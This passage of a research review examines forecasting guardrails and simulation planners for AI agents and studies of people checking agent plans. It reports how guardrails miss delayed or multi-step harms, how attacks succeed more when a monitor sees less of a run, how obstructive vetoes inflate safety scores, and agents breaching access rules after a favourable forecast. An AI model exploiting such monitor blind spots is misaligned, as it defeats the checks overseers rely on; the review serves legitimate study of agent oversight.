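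These results are weaker evidence for forecasting than they appear. Chen and colleagues took the rules from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so the guardrail had the tests' definition of a violation in advance. Showing those rules to the agent was alone enough to produce most of the safety gain on WASP. A company would have to write its own rules without knowing which accidents to expect.

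The largest gains also came from immediate risks, since Chen and colleagues class every attack in WASP as short-term. They identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these on its own and in all 44 with SafePred. They report a 35% completion rate with SafePred on these tasks, but this repeats the figure for all of OS-Harm. Calculating from their other numbers gives 11 completed tasks out of 44, compared with 10 for the agent alone. The direct evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm therefore comes from three tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms.

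SafePred was only slightly better at judging single actions. On recorded WASP runs, it correctly labelled 90.6% of steps as safe or unsafe, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard and 89.4% for an ordinary safety classifier. The classifier raised fewer false alarms, flagging 2.5% of safe steps compared with SafePred's 4.5%.

The choice of world model mattered more. With the two best of six models, the agent followed the rules in 98% to 99% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 35% to 38%. With the other four, it followed the rules in 92% to 94% and completed 19% to 24%, about as many as it completed alone. Some of SafePred's benefit may therefore come from using a strong model to guide a weaker agent. That part of the benefit would shrink if the agent were already as capable as the best available guardrail model.

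### Later designs

Four systems published between June and August 2026 use forecasts in other ways. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the guardrail on the server that supplies an agent's tools, where it can remove a risky tool, such as one that turns off the firewall, before the agent chooses its next action. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model both to forecast how a run will continue and to judge whether it is safe, and rewards forecasts that lead to correct judgments. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which is for agents that operate phone apps, screens the user's request, then predicts in words what each tap will do, and stops the task if the result looks unsafe. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces written forecasts with a small neural network that keeps a numerical summary of the run and takes about 25 milliseconds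 per check.

Each paper reports that its system balances safety and usefulness better than most or all of the rivals it tested, but such comparisons depend heavily on who runs them. When Lin and colleagues tested SafePred on four other benchmarks, it flagged only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 1% to 44% of safe ones. They had little reason to tune a competitor's system, and they had trained DreamGuard on part of one of the benchmarks. Still, these results are far worse than SafePred's original ones, which suggests that SafePred does not work well on new kinds of tasks without further adjustment.

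### No forecast, optional advice or a veto

Scores for a complete guardrail do not isolate the forecast's contribution. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared four agents in three arrangements: with no forecast, with an optional forecasting tool, and with a veto modelled on SafePred. An agent blocked by the veto had to revise its action and submit it for another check. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

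One task set, HarnessAudit, consists of office-type workflows such as filing a compliance report. Its rules limit which tools and files an agent may use and where it may send information. Each violation lowers the rule-adherence score, and the completion score includes partial credit. The other set, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan. Its "safe success" score is the share of all runs that passed the benchmark's checks for both completion and safety.

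Each cell below gives the results for no forecast, optional advice and the veto, in that order.

| Agent | Workflows: rule adherence | Workflows: completion | Household: task success (%) | Household: safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
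| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

In the workflows, the veto improved rule adherence for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. The smallest of these gains may be partly chance, because Zhao and colleagues measured Qwen3.5-27B without forecasts three times, as the baseline for three different predictors, and its adherence ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. Completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra, but hardly changed for the other two.

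In the household tasks, safe success with the veto rose by 12.6 points for Gemini-3.7-Flash, fell by 7.1 for GLM-5.3-Flash, and changed by less than two for the other two agents. GPT-5.6-Terra's results suggest that these scores can vary by several points for other reasons. It never used the optional forecasts in these tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when they were available. The presence of the extra tool may have affected its behaviour, but the forecasts themselves cannot have.

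Forecasts did little for safety when agents could choose whether to use them. In the workflows, the agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of turning an unsafe action into a safe one was at most 20%. Agents also often fail to benefit from accurate simulators.

A favourable forecast can also make an agent too confident. In one workflow, an agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report because filing was irreversible. The predictor found no violation, so the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. The agent might have filed the report without the forecast, but the forecast gave it a reason to stop checking.

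The veto used 6.3 times as many tokens as the agent alone in the workflows (about 850,000 per task instead of 135,000) and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. Most of the actions a guardrail checks are safe anyway, so an operator uses extra tokens on every task to prevent violations in some of them.

### Why an accurate predictor can miss most dangers

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. They gave seven language models the first part of a recorded run and a proposed action, asked whether a given step would break a rule, and compared the answers with what happened.

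Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because most actions are safe. Suppose a run has 200 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but catches none of the dangerous ones. A second predictor flags 4 dangerous actions and 2 safe ones. It is 96% accurate, but its recall, the share of dangerous actions it catches, is only 40%. A third flags 9 dangerous actions and 15 safe ones. It is only 92% accurate, but it misses one dangerous action, while the second misses six. The third would usually make the best guardrail, unless false alarms were very disruptive.

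Some of the seven models had fairly high accuracy but caught few of the risky steps, while some less accurate ones had steadier recall. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the models named at least one of the rules that the step broke. They often did not, especially when they received general safety advice instead of the rules for the task. A correct warning with the wrong reason can still block an action, but it does little to help the agent find a safe alternative.

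Forecasts generally became less reliable at longer horizons. Zhao and colleagues tested up to six steps ahead in the workflows and three in the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first step. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first step while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly steady recall when it judged the later step directly.

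The horizon test is stricter than necessary for a guardrail. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary and then publishes it with people's names included. Only the third step breaks a rule. If a predictor predicts the violation at the second step, the test counts a false alarm there and a miss at the third, even though the warning would have been useful. The predictor also has to predict the agent's next step, and the agent might reasonably have done something else. Part of the decline therefore reflects uncertainty about the agent's choices, which better knowledge of computers or kitchens would not remove.

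Xiong and colleagues found a similar weakness when they limited how much of a run their guardrail received. The early steps of a run often contain little sign of later harm. On average across three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time when the guardrail received the whole run up to the current step, 17.5% when it received only the first half, and 28.0% when it received only the first quarter.

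Predicting what will happen is also a different skill from recognizing danger. SeerGuard's world model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next phone screen, compared with 83.2% for people. Yu and colleagues also tested a model trained to predict screens but given no safety training. It predicted screens slightly better than the model it was built from (71.4% correct against 70.2%) but identified only 51% of unsafe runs, compared with 64% for the original. SeerGuard's own model, trained in both skills, identified 79%, although a third of its warnings were false.

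### Replacing the forecast with something else

If a guardrail works because of what it predicts, changing the prediction should change the result. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the workflows by altering the feedback from the veto.

One version replaced the explanation with readable but irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders, and removed the risk score, the rules and the suggested alternatives. Qwen3.5-27B's adherence rose slightly, from 85.1 with the normal veto to 88.6, but its completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

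The forecast may still have made a difference, because the guardrail kept its real judgment of whether each action was risky and could still block dangerous actions. It only stopped giving useful reasons. With irrelevant explanations, Qwen3.5-27B kept its safety gain but lost about ten points of completion. Gemini-3.7-Flash fell in both adherence and completion, so its safety did benefit from relevant explanations.

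Another version reversed everything, including the judgment that controlled the veto, so the guardrail blocked actions that the predictor rated safe and allowed those it rated dangerous. In a further version, Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecast with a real test: they ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and checked the outcome against the rules. The table gives adherence followed by completion.

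| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini-3.7-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast or veto | 76.8 / 83.6 | 69.5 / 88.1 | 64.4 / 85.7 |
| Normal veto | 85.1 / 82.4 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| Fully inverted forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 |
| Sandbox test | 84.7 / 78.3 | 82.4 / 89.7 | 73.8 / 78.6 |

The inverted forecast gave all three agents their best adherence score, probably because most proposed actions are safe and the inverted guardrail therefore blocked most of them. An agent that does almost nothing loses few points for breaking rules, but it also completes almost no tasks.

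Other guardrails show milder forms of the same effect. On one benchmark, the complete DreamGuard system caught 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on about 10% of safe ones. When Lin and colleagues removed the network that summarizes the run, the system caught every unsafe run but raised false alarms on 74% of safe ones. Without its initial training in predicting what happens next, it also caught every unsafe run, but the false alarm rate was 92%.

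SeerGuard also interferes with harmless tasks. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, it reduced the completion of high-risk phone tasks from about 37% to 13%, but also that of low-risk tasks from about 92% to 65%. These rates are calculated from the weighted averages in Yu and colleagues' main table, which doesn't list them separately. Someone who uses the agent mainly for calendar entries and messages might reasonably turn such a guardrail off.

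The sandbox results are harder to interpret because they differed between models. For Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, running an action in the sandbox produced no better adherence than forecasting its result, so more accurate forecasts of single actions might not have helped them. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, the sandbox raised adherence by about 10 points over the normal veto without lowering completion. Gemini's result suggests that better information can make an agent safer, although Zhao and colleagues emphasize the violations that remained.

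Violations can get past a sandbox because it tests one action at a time and only against the rules it can check. Some harms build up over several steps. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose a confidential document.

A guardrail can also predict a danger correctly and still fail to prevent it. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised the agent to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not support switching off that strip, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor's output still described the strip as live but scored the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring could manage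 it. The guardrail allowed the action, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

### Foresight or obstruction

The inverted forecasts show that a guardrail can improve a safety score just by obstructing the agent, but they don't show that the normal veto works this way. With the normal veto, Qwen3.5-27B gained 8.3 points of adherence and lost only 1.2 points of completion, so the guardrail cannot have worked mainly by preventing it from finishing tasks. Obstruction more plausibly explains part of GLM-5.3-Flash's gain, because its completion fell by nearly as much as its adherence rose.

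Another possible explanation is that a blocked agent has to think again, and its second attempt may be more careful whatever the reason for the block. Some agents notice dangers without an outside forecast. One agent in the household tasks, for example, switched off an electric fan on its own before cleaning it. Zhao and colleagues did not test a veto that blocked actions at random, as often as the normal one did, which would have measured this effect. They also did not test a reactive veto, which checks only the current action and would have shown what looking ahead adds.

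Xiong and colleagues provide the best evidence that the content of a forecast can matter. In their system, JANUS, attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time on average. When they trained the guardrail without the forecasting task, this rose to 14.9%, and the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. When they gave the full system a true summary of what happened next, attacks succeeded only 5.2% of the time, with no loss of completed tasks. If the guardrail worked only by obstructing the agent, more accurate forecasts would not improve it this way. The difference from Zhao and colleagues' results may come from training, since Xiong and colleagues trained their guardrail to use forecasts when judging safety, while the SafePred-style veto relied on instructions to an existing model.

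No people took part in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so the results do not show how well a human supervisor would use the same forecasts. A supervisor might benefit more than the agents did from an explanation of the danger, and could take steps the agents could not, such as moving the mug away from the power strip. But a supervisor might also approve the action out of habit.

The four agents were not among the strongest available in November 2026 either. A stronger agent might make better use of a warning, but it might also foresee more of the dangers itself, which would leave the guardrail with less to add.

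## Language-model agents that simulate actions before taking them

A guardrail uses a forecast to check an action the agent has already chosen, but a planner can use the same kind of forecast to compare several actions before choosing one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues built such a planner, WebDreamer, for agents that operate websites (*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, 2024).

At each step, WebDreamer's language model proposes several actions, drops the irrelevant ones and describes how the page would probably change after each of the rest. It then scores each description by how far the change would advance the user's task. The agent takes the action with the best score, looks at the real page and starts again, which makes WebDreamer a text version of model predictive control. In symbols,

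chosen action = the *a* in *A* that maximizes *V*(*g*, *M*(*o*, *a*)),

where *A* is the set of candidate actions, *o* is the current page, *g* is the user's goal, *M*(*o*, *a*) is the world model's description of the result, and *V* is the estimated value of that result.

Two other systems from the same period use this loop. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents WMA, whose world model is a small language model trained on about 14,000 recorded steps. It describes only what changes on a page, because most of a page stays the same after a click. *SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) simulates broader intentions, such as "explore the website", and a separate component turns the chosen intention into clicks. In their main tests, all three systems looked only one step ahead.

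### An online purchase, step by step

Gu and colleagues illustrate the loop with an agent on a shopping site that can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. The world model describes the page that would follow each action, and the scoring model rates each description as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages several ratings to separate close candidates. In the illustration, "Electronics" scores 0.8, as it would with three ratings of 1 and two of 0.5, so the agent clicks it.

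Suppose the user wants the disk delivered to an office, and the agent later reaches a page with a "Buy now" button and a "Change address" link. The world model predicts that "Buy now" will charge the saved card and send the disk to the user's home, an outcome that scores 0. "Change address" scores 0.5, so the agent clicks it, enters the office address and simulates again. This time "Buy now" scores 1, and the agent places the order. An agent that explored by trial and error on the live site would have discovered the problem only by placing the wrong order, which the browser's back button would not have cancelled.

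However, *V* measures progress on the task, not harm. If "Buy now" also enrolled the user in a paid subscription, the purchase would still look complete, and the scoring model might rate the action 1 even if the forecast included the subscription. To protect against such side effects, a designer has to make avoiding them part of the goal or add a separate veto.

### The first results, from 2024 and 2025

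The early experiments compared these planners with agents that act directly. Two of the experiments also included a tree-search agent, which tries actions on a website and, when a path looks poor, returns to an earlier page to try another. To return, it resets a practice copy of the site and repeats its earlier steps. It cannot reset a live website, so the table has no tree-search results for live sites. The SimuRA experiments did not include tree search.

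| Planner and test | Acts directly | Simulates first | Explores by real trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer, VisualWebArena (233 tasks on practice sites) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| WebDreamer, Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks on live sites) | 26.0% | 37.0% | – |
| WebDreamer, Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks on live sites) | 20.2% | 25.0% | – |
| WMA, WebArena (812 tasks on practice sites) | 13.1% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
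| SimuRA, FlightQA (90 live flight searches) | 14.4% | 32.2% | – |
| SimuRA, FanOutQA (100 multi-site questions) | 20.2% | 29.8% | – |

Simulation beat direct action in every test and came fairly close to real exploration in much less time. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, the direct agent took 88 seconds on average, WebDreamer 179 and tree search 786. WMA took 140 seconds per task, compared with 748 for tree search. Tree search also cost 6.8 times as much in model fees, partly because its agent processed images.

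Some of the gains are small in absolute terms. On Mind2Web-Live, WebDreamer completed only five more tasks than the direct agent. SimuRA's gain on flight searches is larger, at 29 correct answers instead of 13, although a language model judged the answers because flight prices change too often for a fixed answer key. Deng and colleagues also emphasize that SimuRA scored 32.2% and BrowsingAgent, an open-source web agent, scored 0%. But 93% of BrowsingAgent's runs ended in errors operating the browser, so that comparison mostly measures how reliably each agent could click and type. *SiRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues), which uses the system's later name, reports 23% with simulation and 19% without on 100 WebArena tasks.

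Comparing several candidate actions might improve a planner even without forecasts. Gu and colleagues tested this by scoring the candidates directly. This planner succeeded slightly more often than the direct agent but much less often than WebDreamer. Chae and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 WebArena tasks and found that forecasts helped only when they were good enough. Their planner completed 18.0% of tasks without forecasts, 17.5% with forecasts from an untrained model and 22.0% with forecasts from the trained one. When they trained the world model to predict the entire next page instead of only the changes, success fell to 14.5%, lower than without forecasts.

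These success rates are out of date, since nearly all of them come from agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *ATLAS*, a later web agent that also simulates actions before taking them, exceeded the previously published results on WebArena. General-purpose agents have improved too. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 with a search engine, a page reader and a Python sandbox, but no separate simulator, averaged 78.3% on eleven benchmarks in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research. These tasks differ from WebArena's, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

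It is unclear how much of the advantage from simulation would remain with newer models. SimuRA did worse on multi-site questions when its developers switched to later versions of GPT-4o, possibly because those versions responded differently to the same prompts. Deng and colleagues also found that the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini answered only 1.1% and 3.3% of the flight questions when they planned without simulation, and inferred that strong reasoning is no substitute for it. But those models may have done poorly because the prompts suited GPT-4o better.

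### How a planner exploits forecast errors

*WebSynthesis* (2025), a paper on creating training data for web agents, identifies the realism of the world model as the main limit on planners like WebDreamer and WMA. Chae and colleagues examined 50 of their world model's wrong forecasts. Of these, 42% included something that did not exist, such as a product that the shop did not sell. Another 26% were wrong about how part of a page worked. For example, the model predicted that a search would succeed although the agent had not deleted the old text from the search box. Most of the rest were too vague to be useful.

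WebDreamer performed best when it simulated one step ahead. With two or three steps it performed worse, but still better than the direct agent. To simulate a second step, the language model has to propose an action on a page it has itself predicted, and it tended to propose convenient actions that the predicted page did not offer. The simulated paths then all seemed to lead towards the goal, so the scoring model could no longer distinguish between them.

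Searching through more actions can also make errors more harmful, even when the agent plans only one step ahead. Suppose a user wants a refundable flight. One candidate action has an 80% chance of getting it, and every other candidate has a 20% chance. The world model forecasts the first correctly. It usually forecasts the others correctly too, but in 5% of cases it adds a false detail, such as free cancellation on a non-refundable ticket, and predicts certain success. The planner always takes the action with the highest predicted chance of success, so each added candidate makes it more likely to pass over the best action.

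| Poor candidates considered | Chance that at least one is overrated | Average forecast for the chosen action | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 83% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 93% | 42% |
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% | 20% |

With 20 poor candidates, for example, the chance that the world model overrates none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The planner then succeeds 0.36 × 80% + 0.64 × 20% = 42% of the time. As the search widens, the predicted results improve but the actual success rate falls, because the world model still rates 95% of poor candidates correctly, but choosing the highest-rated candidate favors the 5% it overrates.

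A wider search may also find better actions, which this example leaves out. Chae and colleagues found that WMA generally completed more tasks when it sampled more candidates, so in their tests the benefit of extra options outweighed the harm from the extra errors. They did not report how often the planner chose an action because of an invented detail.

Repeating the simulation helps if the errors are independent. If the planner in the example simulated each candidate twice and averaged the forecasts, a poor candidate with one wrong forecast would average only 60%, below the good one's 80%. The planner would choose badly only if both simulations of the same poor candidate were wrong. With 20 poor candidates, the chance of that is about 5% instead of 64%. But if the world model always predicts that the airline allows free cancellation, both simulations will contain the same error. SimuRA scores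 each predicted result 20 times, which reduces random variation in the scores but cannot remove an invented detail from the prediction.

Acting also reveals errors, because the agent sees the real page after every step. If a click leads to a page without the expected button, the agent can usually go back, but it cannot undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. A forecast error therefore does the most harm on irreversible clicks, which simulation is supposed to make safer. A guardrail that used the same world model would offer little protection, since it would also predict free cancellation and allow the purchase.

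### When the agent controls the simulator

In WebDreamer, ordinary program code has the language model simulate each candidate action, then selects the one with the best score. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models, which process images as well as text, as agents that had to manage a simulator themselves. Each model worked first without knowing about the simulator, then with the option of using it. The interactive tasks also included a condition in which the model had to simulate before acting.

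The interactive tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, navigating a room, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The simulator was a copy of the task in its current state, so an agent could try a move and see exactly what would happen without changing its position in the real task.

| Model | Success, simulator hidden | Success, simulator optional | Runs in which the model used it |
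|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Access to a perfect simulator lowered the average success of six models. Qian and colleagues describe the loss as up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick's average fell by 8 percentage points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average. The published usage rates imply 684 runs per model, so GPT-5's one-point gain is about seven runs and could easily be chance. GPT-5 gained more on the frozen lake task, from 77% to 89%, though that task had only 64 runs. When Qian and colleagues made simulation compulsory, average success across the models fell on all four tasks, and by more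 than when it was optional.

The models also answered questions about images, such as how objects would be arranged from another viewpoint. Here the simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that produced pictures of the imagined scene. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never did. No model's average accuracy changed by more than one point. The generated pictures were sometimes poor, so an agent may have been right to ignore them.

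Poor forecasts cannot explain the losses in the interactive tasks. Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the forecasts they received. Some agents kept simulating and revising their plans without making progress, and others misread the result or lost track of the task. Agents also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured, which can show that the action is bad but not that another would be better. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, as WebDreamer's code does.

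The experiment's design may have added to the losses. In the published procedure, each simulation uses one of a limited number of turns, so an agent that runs more simulations has fewer turns left for real actions. Runs with more simulations succeeded less often, which fits this explanation. But agents may also have simulated more on difficult tasks, where they would have failed more often anyway.

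Chae and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest that models can use accurate forecasts when someone else sets up the comparison between actions. They gave GPT-4o ten possible actions on a web page, only one of which was correct. It chose correctly 53% of the time from the page alone and 73% of the time when it also saw each action's outcome. The agents in Qian and colleagues' study had equally accurate information available, but they had to decide which actions to simulate and when to stop. Zhao and colleagues' guardrail experiments also left that decision to the agent when forecasts were optional, and the optional forecasts did little to improve safety.

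### Teaching an agent when to simulate

Qian and colleagues propose training agents with rewards for informative simulations and penalties for repeated ones. *Dyna-Think* describes a related method that first trains a model to predict or critique the results of actions and then trains it to choose better actions.

Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a model, SR²AM, to decide at every turn whether to make a new plan, continue the current one or act without planning. A plan describes the current situation, a proposed action and the expected result, and may cover several steps. The same language model writes these predictions as part of its reasoning, so SR²AM has no separate simulator.

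To create training examples, Deng and colleagues recorded another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solving problems. A language model then marked the turns that needed a plan and rewrote the relevant reasoning in the plan format. The team trained SR²AM on about 10,800 examples, then used reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers.

The finished model has 30 billion parameters and averaged 71.3% on eleven benchmarks, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.4. MiroThinker, an agent of similar size without this kind of planning, scored 74.2% but used about twice as many reasoning tokens per task (11,295, compared with 5,518).

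These totals do not isolate the benefit of simulation, because the agents were trained differently. Deng and colleagues therefore removed parts of the method one at a time, before reinforcement learning, and tested each version three times on 330 questions.

| Version | Correct answers | Reasoning tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| Plans without explicit predicted results | 65.2% | 4,602 |
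| No option to skip planning | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| No free-form reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
| Trained on DeepSeek's original reasoning | 65.3% | 3,844 |
| Complete method after reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 5,414 |

Explicit predictions raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 more correct answers in 990 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the model's ability came from ordinary free-form reasoning. Letting the model skip planning cut token use by about a tenth, but training on DeepSeek's original reasoning gave nearly the same accuracy with even fewer tokens.

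Reinforcement learning increased accuracy by about six points but did little to make planning more selective. The share of turns with a plan rose from 84% to 86%, and plans became 23% longer on average. SR²AM mostly learned to look further ahead when it planned. Deng and colleagues note that it still sometimes planned too much on simple tasks. They did not check how often its predictions came true. Its tools could only search the web, read pages and run code in a sandbox, so the tests could not show whether it would pause before an irreversible purchase.

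An agent can also simulate an entire task before taking any real action. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested this on 24 tasks that required several online tools. The ordinary agent called a tool, read the result and decided what to do next. The simulating agents used a world model to work out the full sequence of calls before executing it.

All of the simulating agents' tool calls succeeded, compared with 77.7% of the ordinary agent's. But the simulating agents scored lower on fulfilling the user's request, at 31% to 39% versus the ordinary agent's 46.8%. They also used more tokens, up to 302,000 per task rather than 49,000. The ordinary agent could learn from its failed calls and try again. To save money, Ganapavarapu and Patel did not let the simulating agents revise their plans during execution, so these agents lost the main advantage of a closed loop.

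Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that ordinary scores undervalue simulation, and propose a measure that rewards successful calls and penalizes unnecessary ones. The agent that made the fewest calls scored a perfect 100 on this measure but had the lowest task-completion score. An agent can avoid failed calls by attempting little, much as the obstructed agents in Zhao and colleagues' study avoided breaking rules.

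How much it helps to avoid a failed call depends on what the call does. A failed weather query wastes a few seconds and may show the agent how to correct its request, so trying it is often more efficient than simulating it. A mistaken bank transfer may be impossible to reverse, which justifies using many more tokens on forecasting. None of these experiments trained an agent to distinguish between these two kinds of call.

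## People checking AI plans and advice

The agents in the simulation studies worked without a supervisor. If an agent shows its plan to a person before acting, the person might catch an error. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers said they did little monitoring while an agent ran, but often revised its plan with it beforehand. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how well people do this with everyday errands.

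### Six errands and an agent that plans first

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. It first wrote a numbered plan with sub-steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as buying currency or booking a flight. All actions took place in a simulation, without real money.

He and colleagues divided 248 people into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another had to accept the plan but supervised its execution by approving each proposed action, giving feedback or specifying a different action. A third group did both, and the last did neither. Every participant did all six tasks and earned £0.05 for each top-quality plan and each correct result.

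The experiment tested four hypotheses, and the data supported none of them. The first two were that editing the plan would make people better at judging which plans to trust (H1) and improve results (H2). The other two were that supervising execution would make people better at judging whether the outcome was right (H3) and improve results (H4).

In the table, the plan scores are expert ratings out of 5, and the last four columns give the share of correct results.

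| Task | Agent's plan | Plan after editing | No involvement | Editing only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card repayment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
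| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences between the average success rates are small enough to be due to chance. Human involvement clearly made a difference in three of the tasks, and in one of those it did harm.

The currency plan put buying euros and selling dollars into one main step. Since the agent performs one action per main step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. People who supervised only the execution could not fix this, because they could no longer add a step. People who edited the plan could split the step in two, but only 10% to 13% of them got a correct result.

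The plan for the Japan trip was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When people supervised the execution, the success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, but more than three quarters of them still let the wrong trip go ahead.

In the alarm task, both the plan and the agent's usual execution were correct, and editing lowered the success rate.

Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who supervised execution reported more effort. Both groups were less confident about the stage they had worked on, but this did not make them more discerning.

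### Why edits spoiled good plans and wrong plans passed

Editing a plan that already has the top rating can't improve that rating but can lower it. To recognize that such a plan is already right, an editor has to know how the agent will read it. He et al. note that participants could not see how a step would become an action. Some complained that the sub-steps were too detailed, but those sub-steps held the dates and amounts the agent needed. The delete button removed a step and all its sub-steps, and participants used it 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. For example, someone might delete the step that cancels Thursday's morning alarm, assuming that the new evening alarm replaces it, and the agent would then leave both alarms set.

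This problem could grow as agents improve, because fewer of the plans that people change will have needed it.

Participants were no better at recognizing the flawed plans. He et al. asked whether people trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted the answer as calibrated if they trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other. The average score was 0.50. The published scores imply that people who could not edit the plans trusted about 87% of the correct ones and about 87% of the flawed ones, so their trust was unrelated to a plan's quality.

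The measure is somewhat unfair to participants. The agent got the right result on the credit card task 78% of the time without help, yet trusting its plan counted as a mistake. Trusting the Japan plan counted as good judgment, although it nearly always led to the wrong booking. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust. It never worked unedited, but 80% to 89% of the people who had to accept it trusted it. The three flawed plans were also for the three tasks that pilot participants considered riskiest, so the experiment cannot show whether people are more careful when more is at stake.

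The flawed plans were convincing because they had the same orderly structure as the good ones and covered most of what the user had asked for. Their faults were in how the agent would carry them out. One participant reported having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Anchoring bias may have contributed, since all the participants saw the agent's plan before they had made one themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this bias, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own.

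About a third of the runs with a top-rated plan still failed, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action, so even perfect judgment of plans would not have prevented every failure.

### Checking the work of newer agents

People have similar trouble with agents that use newer, better models than GPT-3.5-turbo. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers that a web agent running on GPT-5 had already produced, half of which were wrong. Each person judged four answers using the agent's ordinary log of steps and screenshots, and four using a new interface that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

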